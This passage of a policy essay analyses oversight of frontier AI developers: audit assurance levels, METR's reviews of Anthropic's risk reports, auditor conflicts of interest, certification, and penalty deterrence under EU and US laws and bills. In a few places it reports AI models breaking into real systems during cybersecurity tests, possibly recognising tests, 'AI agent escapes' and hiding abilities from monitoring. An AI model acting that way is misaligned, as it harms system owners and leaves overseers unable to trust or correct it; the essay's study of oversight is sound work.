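A high level means the auditor is confident in the findings, even if they are bad. An AAL-3 audit might establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Findings can go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

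In January 2026 the proposal described AAL-1 as achievable and recommended it for frontier AI generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. AAL-1 and AAL-2 are better at finding honest mistakes than fraud, but a developer in a race may have a strong reason to hide a problem. The proposal itself advises using higher levels where companies are under strong pressure to cut corners. Some of its many contributors work for organisations that carry out or promote such assessments, including METR, so they aren't neutral about how much auditing the industry needs.

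### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risks from its models up to 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. The section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic had Claude review the assessment, which might catch errors but is hardly independent. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, having called it very low in February.

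METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers describe their assessment as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. A year earlier, for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also used other internal documents, written answers and staff interviews.

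The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. This is weaker reassurance, since it will stop applying if the models become capable enough.

The reviewers could not rule out misalignment, and they called the report "far from adequate" for doing so with confidence. They also doubted that the methods used would have revealed a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a light review can therefore be useful if the reviewer sees more than the public does.

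Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Readers cannot verify this last claim, and a veto can make reviewers more cautious even if the company never uses it.

A second pair of assessments, published on 5 November, were based on much better access. METR received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated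 AI research since February, so it was both setting the limit and judging whether it had reached it.

The extra access made it harder for readers to check the conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. That right is a useful minimum for any audit because it lets readers tell how much they are taking on trust.

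Preparing material for an outsider can reveal mistakes before the outsider sees it. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while collecting material for METR, staff came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth incident in them. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

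Anthropic has since agreed to give six METR researchers the kind of access its employees have. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed this but argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Krell noted that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, yet large banks have teams of resident examiners. Six people would have trouble just reading everything. They could still cover a few narrow subjects well if they, rather than Anthropic, choose the subjects.

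### When the audited company chooses and pays

An auditor that depends on a developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. The companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to hire independent auditors, but each will choose its own.

Suppose an auditor has five clients, and each will bring it $1m a year in profit for five years. If it loses developer A by writing a harsh report, it loses $5m. If it writes a lenient report and somebody exposes it, it loses all five clients, worth $25m. The lenient report pays better unless the chance of exposure is above 20%. An auditor whose only client is A would lose $5m either way, so the risk of exposure gives it no reason to be honest unless exposure is certain. More generally, for an auditor with n equal clients, the harsh report pays better only if the chance of exposure is above 1/n. This is a problem for a market in which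 a few developers might each employ their own auditor.

Refusing payment reduces an auditor's conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees for its evaluations. But according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, including for its other research. A company that disliked a report could withdraw both. METR may be less vulnerable than an auditor with one client, since it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But if one group examines most of the industry, its blind spots affect every assessment.

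The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in India. In the state of Gujarat, certain polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. About half the plants carried on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

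- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- other technicians measured some of the same emissions again, without warning the auditor;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). In the repeat measurements, 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were also more truthful under the new ones, which suggests that the rules mattered more than the auditors' character. The plants also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

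The central fund would be easy to copy for AI. A government could charge each developer a fee and pay the auditors itself. Random assignment would work less well with only three or four qualified auditors, but it would still stop a developer from dismissing one that wrote a harsh report. Repeat measurements would be harder to copy. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again in a day and compare the numbers, while two competent teams could study a model for weeks and honestly disagree about whether it is misaligned. A second team could still rerun a sample of tests on the same version of the model, or check whether the auditor had read the documents it cited.

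The experiment made all its changes at once, so it is limited evidence of what would happen if a government adopted only the central fund. The plants also had a regulator that could punish them for high readings. An accurate report on an AI developer might have much less effect if nobody could act on it.

Competition between inspectors may make them more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million car emissions tests from more than 11,000 private testing stations in New York State. The state restricted test prices, so stations had little room to compete on price. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New stations seemed to use leniency to build business.

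The data came from ordinary tests, not an experiment, so areas with many stations may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. But it makes sense that drivers who can easily go to another station would reward a lenient one.

AI companies have far fewer auditors to choose from than New York drivers have garages, so they can't shop around as easily. But a single developer may provide most of an auditor's income, while a driver provides only a tiny part of a garage's. Encouraging more audit firms could also backfire if developers still chose their auditors. More firms would ease the staff shortage and might bring in better methods, but those benefits are safer to pursue once someone other than the developer assigns the work.

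### Licensing the verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, an annual audit checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, while licensed independent verification organisations separately judge whether its precautions are good enough. Separating the two is sensible because a company can follow its framework fully and still take inadequate precautions.

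A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. An applicant would have to submit a plan setting out its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and the qualifications of its staff. It would also have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- the organisation's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
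- it has departed from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a change has compromised its independence;
- models it verified do not keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has failed to meet its other duties under the verification rules.

The fourth ground has an important exception. An organisation keeps its licence if it identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction, and can show that the failure happened because the developer didn't make that correction. This rewards verifiers for reporting problems and partly offsets the pressure to please a client. But "acceptable" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is very difficult to judge, so an organisation about to lose its licence could dispute it for a long time.

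After each assessment, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it was doing about any recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether this response was enough, and the developer would have to report the main findings and the opinion to the Under Secretary. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report this within seven days. The verifier would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then consider an emergency order.

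Under the bill, a developer that refused access or skipped the assessment could face a penalty of up to $1m a day. But the bill sets no penalty for rejecting the verifier's recommendations, and it doesn't require a favourable opinion for release.

The bill is weaker on who chooses the auditor or verification organisation. It bans payments that depend on the result of the annual compliance audit, and bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for verification organisations to later regulations. In both cases the developer does the hiring, as the Gujarat plants did under the old system, and a ban on paying for a particular result doesn't stop it from choosing someone else the next year.

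Verifiers would also have broad protection from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. There is a reasonable case for some protection, since few organisations would take the work if one disaster at a client could bankrupt them. But with so little risk of being sued, a careless verifier would mainly fear losing its licence. If there were only two verifiers, the government might hesitate to revoke a licence, because all the developers would then depend on the remaining verifier.

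The requirement could be slow to take effect. A very large developer would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the government first licensed one with room for clients. If no applicant qualified, the requirement wouldn't start. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

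### Government assessors

If government staff did the assessments, as Khan suggests, developers would no longer choose their assessors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency already supervises American national banks this way. Its examiners are government employees whom the banks pay for through compulsory fees, and a bank can't replace an examiner who writes a harsh report.

The main difficulty is hiring examiners, because frontier companies can pay far more than the government. A single government team might also keep using a bad test because no competitor would have a reason to point out its flaws. And examiners who answer to a political appointee might treat the administration's friends and enemies differently, which is a more serious worry after the unpublished order against Anthropic's models in June.

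The government could combine the two approaches by collecting a fee from developers, licensing several private verifiers, and assigning one to each company for a fixed period. It could then recheck some of the verifiers' work. With five very large developers and two assessments each per year, rechecking one in five assessments would mean two rechecks a year, which a small government team could manage. This would bring most of the Gujarat reforms to AI without requiring the government to employ every expert. Verifiers would still need protection from political pressure, such as fixed contracts that officials can't end early without giving reasons.

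### What makes a certificate binding

An auditor's report might run to a hundred pages and include several warnings. A buyer without time to read it may want a certificate, which gives a simple answer that is easier to use but also easier to misunderstand.

The most important detail of a certificate is its scope. In January 2025, Anthropic announced its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The certificate covers the company's management system, such as how it assigns responsibilities and reviews risks, but doesn't certify that any particular model is safe. A certificate for a model would need the same details as a signed test record, and a buyer would have to check that those details matched the product on sale.

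Certificates also need an expiry date. Those for management standards usually last three years, with a shorter audit every year. This may suit a company's procedures, but it is far too long for a model that changes every few weeks. A model's certificate should lapse whenever an update triggers a new test, and after a few months even without one.

The issuer should be able to withdraw the certificate before it expires. To know when to do so, it needs the developer to have a duty to report incidents and changes. The people relying on the certificate also need to know when it is withdrawn. A public register works better for this than a badge on a website, since a cloud company can suspend a model as soon as its entry is removed.

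Even a certificate that meets all these conditions binds developers only if somebody refuses to deal with those who don't have one. Suppose some buyers in the market that A and B share will accept only certified models, and certification requires the $5m check and the three-week delay. An uncertified developer loses those buyers to a certified rival. If these buyers account for more than about 21% of sales, A earns more by getting certified whatever B does. If they account for only 5%, both developers will probably skip certification.

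Hosts can refuse to list uncertified models, and governments can refuse to buy them. Brundage and colleagues recommend building audits into public purchasing, with especially strong requirements in areas such as health and defence. Insurers could also put pressure on developers. In the original example, A gains $15m by skipping the check, so an insurer would have to charge A at least $15m more for being uncertified to cancel that gain. This would work only if A needed the insurance. Brundage and colleagues want governments that buy AI to require frontier companies to have explicit cover for AI risks. They also want these governments to decide quickly whether ordinary policies may exclude those risks.

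A law has the widest effect, because it can forbid sales without a certificate. It also does the most damage when the certificate is wrong, since buyers may assume the government has taken care of safety.

### Self-declaration and delegated certification

The cheapest way to show that a product meets a standard is self-declaration, in which the company that makes it carries out the assessment, signs the result and is responsible if it turns out to be false. The EU's AI Act uses this approach for most of the systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The company doesn't have to wait for an official, and buyers know that the assurance comes from the company itself.

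Outside certification puts another organisation's name and judgement behind the claim, but that organisation may examine less than buyers suppose. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French breast implant maker that secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. The manufacturer knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. A developer with several weeks' notice of an AI audit could likewise switch on a filter it normally leaves off.

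Under delegated certification, an authority lets a company's own employees do some of the certifying. Boeing's 737 MAX, which was certified this way, is a difficult case for any regime that relies on certificates. Airlines could not fly the aircraft without the mandatory certificate, yet two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised a unit of Boeing employees to check that designs met federal rules. These employees acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. Boeing was also rushing to compete with a new Airbus model. In a 2016 internal survey that the House transportation committee later published, 39% of the employees who responded reported potential undue pressure.

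Both crashes involved MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions and could act on a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and extended the software to low-speed flight. Key FAA officials didn't know about these changes. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training crews needed. The group left MCAS out of its report, and airlines' manuals and training materials didn't mention it.

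This resembles a developer changing a model after testing without telling the tester. Comparing hashes would reveal that something had changed, but the FAA would still have needed staff who understood why it mattered. The agency had delegated so much of the work that it depended on Boeing for that understanding.

The FAA was also slow to withdraw its approval. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and told airlines to remind pilots how to respond. It grounded the fleet only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so. An authority that has certified a product may find it embarrassing to admit a mistake, so it may be better to give different people the power to withdraw approval.

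Delegation has reasonable arguments in its favour. The FAA had relied on it in some form for decades, and flying became extremely safe over that period. In 2019 the agency's acting head told senators that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8bn. Company engineers also know their aircraft better than any outside inspector could. Congress kept the system after the crashes, but in 2020 it gave the FAA more say over who serves in these company units and banned managers from interfering with their work.

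The cost argument is much weaker for frontier AI, because an agency would have only a handful of companies to examine, compared with the thousands of manufacturers, parts and modifications that the FAA oversees. The argument about knowledge is stronger, since a developer's staff may be the only people who understand a new model well. An agency could use those staff as witnesses, with legal protection if they report a problem, and have somebody else sign the certificate.

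## How large and how certain penalties must be

If an auditor finds that developer A skipped a required check, A loses little unless somebody acts on the finding. The penalty needed to deter A depends on how much A gains by skipping the check and how likely A is to be penalized for it.

### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard approach in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). Someone who weighs costs and benefits will break a rule if the gain is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. So a penalty deters A only if

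p × F > g

where F is the penalty, p is the chance that A has to pay it, and g is A's net gain from skipping the check. In the running example, g is $15m. If p is 30%, F has to be above $50m. A fine of $1m fails even when A is certain to pay it, because A still comes out $14m ahead.

| Chance that A has to pay | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | $300m |
| 10% | $150m |
| 30% | $50m |
| 60% | $25m |
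| 100% | $15m |

A pays only if somebody notices the skipped check, the regulator decides to act, and the penalty survives an appeal. If the chances of these three steps are 60%, 70% and 70%, the chance that A pays, p, is about 29%, and the penalty must be above $51m to deter A. An audit that raises the chance of noticing to 95% lowers the required penalty to $32m. But if the regulator acts on only one case in ten, p is below 7% even with the audit, and the penalty must be about $226m.

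Becker pointed out that a government can raise a fine almost for free, while catching more offenders costs money. Taken literally, this implies very few audits and enormous fines. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell review several reasons for caution in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000), including that offenders may be unable to pay. Mistaken penalties also weaken deterrence. If q is the chance that the regulator punishes a developer that took the check, the condition becomes (p − q) × F > g. With p at 30%, raising q from zero to 10% raises the penalty A must face from $50m to $75m.

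Research on crime also suggests that certainty matters more than severity. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much stronger evidence for deterrence from a higher chance of getting caught than from longer sentences. Companies may weigh penalties more carefully than individual offenders do, but the Volkswagen case is a reason not to rely on large maximum fines. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. The maximum fine was $37,500 a car, or about $18bn for the 482,000 cars that regulators first identified, yet the cheating went on for years, until outside researchers measured emissions on the road. A developer that submits one model for testing and releases another would be cheating in much the same way.

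### What the laws allow

The EU has the highest maximum fine now in force. *Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15m, whichever is higher. The Commission must first hear the company and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

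The American state laws allow far smaller penalties. In California, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1m for each, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets the same limit for a first violation and $3m for each later one. SB 315 in Illinois, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, uses New York's figures, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also penalises large developers that fail to have their annual audit.

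Legislators in California and New York had considered larger sums. A California Legislature analysis lists a cut in SB 53's maximum penalty from $10m to $1m. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's limits fell from $10m and $30m. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, penalties under California's earlier bill, SB 1047, could reach 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $500m to train, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $50m, about what the example requires at a 30% chance. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

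Bills in Congress mostly use daily fines. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would count each day of a continuing violation separately. The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain a way to shut down their models and to report serious incidents. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to take part in government testing before release. Unusually, it sets a minimum fine, which is $1m a day according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

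| Law or bill | Size of fine | Main triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Breaking the rules for these models; withholding or misstating information; ignoring a required measure; refusing access for an evaluation | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1m per violation | Missing documents; false statements; unreported incidents; breaking the company's own framework | In force |
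| New York's RAISE Act | Up to $1m, then $3m per later violation | Similar to California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Up to $1m, then $3m per later violation | Similar to California, plus a missing audit | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1m per violation per day; up to $10m a day for breaching an emergency order; $10,000 a day for failing to register | Breaking the reporting, audit or verification rules | Not passed |
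| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $2m a day; up to $20m a day for breaching the emergency rules | No shutdown capability; unreported incidents; disobeying an order | Not passed |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | At least $1m a day | Refusing to take part in testing; releasing a model without complying | Not passed |

None of the state maximums would deter A by itself. A skipped check might involve several violations, such as a missing report and a false statement, but A would need to commit more than 15 at $1m each before the fines exceeded its gain. A public finding that A broke the law could also frighten customers and help people suing the company. If A were fined $1m once, that publicity would have to cost it about $14m more to deter it.

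The total of daily fines depends on how long the violation lasts. At $1m a day and a 30% chance of punishment, the fines would have to run for more than 50 days to deter A. A could also release its model at once and take the three-week check afterwards. The fines would then total $21m, an expected cost of $6.3m. A would still gain, because skipping the wait is worth $10m to it even after it pays for the check.

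The difference between a percentage and a fixed sum is clearest for a large company. OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025 was about $13bn, or $36m a day. California's $1m maximum is about 40 minutes of that revenue. The EU's maximum would be about $390m, and a 30% chance of that fine would outweigh a gain of up to $117m. The AI Kill Switch Act's top rate of $20m a day would take more than half of the company's daily revenue. OpenAI has presumably grown since, so the EU's maximum would be higher now, but the other two would be the same.

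So far these penalties are mostly threats. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly within weeks. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" up to then. California doesn't appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53 either.

The first fine could matter much more than its size suggests. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the effect came from other mills, whose managers evidently began to take the regulator more seriously. There are far fewer frontier developers than paper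 mills, and all of them would hear about a fine on a rival within hours.

### Refusing or withdrawing a model

A fine makes a developer pay for a head start it has already had. Other sanctions can take away the head start or threaten things a company values more than money.

| Sanction | Who can impose it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | A regulator or court | Months to years |
| Refusal of release | The host, or an agency with the legal power | Immediately |
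| Withdrawal of a model | The host, the developer under a government order | Hours to days |
| Exclusion from a shared pipeline | The host | Days |
| Exclusion from public contracts | Government buyers | Immediately for a suspension, months for a longer ban |
| Liability for harm | A court, after a victim sues | Years |
| Personal punishment of executives | Prosecutors and courts | Years |

Refusal has the great advantage that the host will almost certainly notice a missing test result. A developer that can't release without the check gains nothing by skipping it, so fines are needed only against cheating. The threat is also fairly credible, because making A wait three weeks costs the host little. But a host that takes a 10% commission on A's $50m in sales would lose $5m by banning A altogether, and customers might follow A elsewhere. A will know that a host that depends on it will probably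 prefer a short refusal to a ban.

The June order against Anthropic's models shows how fast a government can withdraw a model. Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the models were offline by the next day. The suspension also covered other companies' platforms, including Amazon's Bedrock, and was commercially costly, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

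The government lifted the order on 30 June, so it lasted almost as long as the check in the example. If a withdrawal of that length cost A $20m in sales, the value of its head start, the threat of withdrawal would deter A only if the chance of it happening was above 75%.

The June order also gave developers a poor incentive to take checks, because Anthropic had already spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations. The government acted because it believed somebody had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Whoever was right, a government that withdraws checked models as readily as unchecked ones raises q along with p, so developers fear it more but have no more reason to take the check.

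The end of the order shows how dependence weakens this sanction. The government let selected American companies and its own agencies use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the restrictions completely. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Critics complained that the shutdown had given Chinese developers time to catch up. Foreign customers also noticed the shutdown. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) relays a report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. A government can therefore credibly threaten a short withdrawal, but a long one would hurt its own agencies and exporters.

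The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a model slowed or shut down. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be treated as denied. The Secretary could act only after a serious incident, such as a model hiding its abilities from monitoring, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100m in damage. The power would therefore be of little use against a developer that had merely skipped a check.

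### Exclusion, liability and prison

American agencies can suspend a contractor immediately during an investigation and can bar it from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. Suppose federal work earns A $20m a year in profit. A three-year ban would cost A $60m, so a 30% chance of one would mean an expected loss of $18m, more than the gain from skipping. If federal work earned A only $5m a year, the expected loss would be $4.5m. The threat of exclusion is therefore strongest against the companies that sell most to the government, which may also be the ones it least wants to lose.

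In 2005, American prosecutors were considering charges against KPMG over illegal tax shelters. An indictment had destroyed Arthur Andersen three years earlier, and losing KPMG would have left large companies with only three major auditors. The prosecutors settled for $456m and outside monitoring. With about five frontier developers in the United States, officials would face similar pressure not to exclude one. They could make the threat of exclusion more believable by limiting it to the unchecked model or to new contracts, and by keeping a second supplier ready.

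Victims bring liability cases, so the government doesn't have to punish its own supplier. Liability also rises with the harm, so a court doesn't need to guess in advance how dangerous a skipped check was. But the New York and Illinois laws give victims no new right to sue over a violation, so they have to rely on existing law. New York's law also expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible. A record that the developer skipped a compulsory check would help victims prove carelessness, but they would still have to link the skipped check to their injury.

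Personal punishment affects managers who might regard a company fine as somebody else's money. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully breached an emergency order, or directed others to do so, could face a fine of up to $1m and ten years in prison. An executive who skipped an ordinary assessment would face no similar penalty. Prosecutors would have to prove what the executive knew, which is hard when many people contribute to a release. Even so, an American court sentenced a Volkswagen manager to seven years in prison in 2017 for his part in the emissions fraud. A government that depends on a company can also prosecute an executive more easily than it can punish the company, because the company can replace the executive and keep supplying the government.

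### Concealment and leniency

Heavier penalties give developers more reason to hide violations. Suppose the penalty is $60m and p is 30%. Skipping the check then carries an expected penalty of $18m, so A does not skip it. If A could spend $2m hiding the evidence to reduce p to 10%, the total expected cost of skipping would fall to $8m, and A would skip. Raising the penalty to $140m would deter A again, but a violator would then have reason to spend up to $28m on the same reduction in p. A separate penalty for concealment works better. Adding $100m to the original $60m for developers caught hiding a violation would raise the expected cost of skipping and hiding to $18m, without increasing the penalty for those that hide nothing.

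Giving the European Commission misleading information is itself grounds for a fine, and the state laws penalise materially false statements. Employees can make hiding violations much riskier by reporting them, and Illinois will require large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers and violations internally.

The other remedy is to reduce the penalty for self-reporting. The reduced penalty must be larger than A's gain, or A could skip the check, confess and still profit. It must also be smaller than the expected penalty for staying silent. With a full penalty of $60m and a 30% chance of paying it, the reduced penalty should be between $15m and $18m. This narrow range disappears if the chance of paying the full penalty falls below 25%, so leniency depends on audits and can't replace them.

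A US Environmental Protection Agency policy lets the agency cancel the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and repairs it. The agency can still take back the money the company gained from the violation.

Evidence from price-fixing cartels is encouraging. In 1993 the US Justice Department strengthened its offer of immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) found that discoveries of cartels rose soon afterwards and then fell below their earlier level. One would expect this pattern if the policy first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. The comparison is imperfect, because cartel members race to confess before their partners do, while a developer that skips a check alone has no partner who might confess first.

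The planned EU proceedings could discourage developers from disclosing incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed theirs themselves, although Hugging Face and the other victims might have discovered the break-ins anyway. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider voluntary disclosure and good faith when setting a fine. The EU's clause requires fines to be proportionate, which probably leaves room for leniency, but it doesn't mention self-reporting. A published discount on fines for self-reported incidents would give developers a much clearer reason to disclose them.

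### Companies that cannot pay

If A's assets are worth $40m, a $500m penalty deters it no more than a $40m one, and p has to be above 37.5% for either to work. So for small developers, more frequent audits are more useful than larger fines.

Liability for a catastrophe has the same weakness on a larger scale. The $40m expected harm to the public in the example could be a 4% chance of a $1bn disaster. A company worth $200m could pay at most $200m in damages, so its expected payment would be at most $8m, well short of A's $15m gain. A law could require the company to buy insurance or deposit money before release, so that funds would be available to pay damages.

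Large fixed fines can also be needlessly destructive. The EU's €15m maximum would take half a year's revenue from a company with a turnover of €30m. California, New York and Illinois reserve their main penalties for developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $1m a day would apply to every developer above its computing threshold, so it would be left to the courts to fine smaller ones less.

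Delay also weakens fines. If A expects to pay in three years and discounts future payments by 10% a year, a $50m fine deters it only as much as an immediate fine of about $38m. The fine would have to be about $67m to deter A as much as $50m paid immediately. Before anyone is hurt, a regulator can fine a developer for skipping a check, whereas a victim can sue only after an injury. But even a prompt fine leaves the unchecked model in use. Where one failure could kill thousands of people, the main sanction has to be blocking the model's release, with fines for developers that evade the block.

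### Shortcuts that do no harm

A large penalty can stop a developer from taking a shortcut that would have been worth taking. Suppose repeating the check for a trivial update would cost A $2m in delay, while skipping it would cause only $100,000 of expected harm to the public. If skipping carries a 30% chance of a $50m penalty, the expected penalty is $15m, so A repeats the check. The models of AI races had the same problem, because punishing all risk-taking also discouraged risks that were worth taking.

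Polinsky and Shavell describe an alternative in which the penalty equals the harm divided by the chance of paying it. A would then face about $333,000 for skipping the check on the update, and would sensibly skip it. For skipping the original check, which exposes the public to $40m of expected harm, it would face $133m. The regulator wouldn't need to know how much A stood to gain, but it would have to estimate the harm, and for a new model the developer may be the only party with good evidence. Clear rules about which updates need a new check are probably easier to apply than a separate estimate for each one.

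Graduated sanctions help with honest mistakes. New York and Illinois triple the maximum penalty for repeat violations. The FRONTIER Act would usually give a developer notice and a chance to correct the problem before an emergency order. The lower steps can't consist only of warnings, though, because in Shimshack and Ward's study, sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect on the mills' compliance.

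Grace periods need particular care. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a minor violation or technical defect wouldn't count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late form, but if a law applied the same rule to a three-week safety check, a company could release its model before the check and still complete the check nine days before the deadline.
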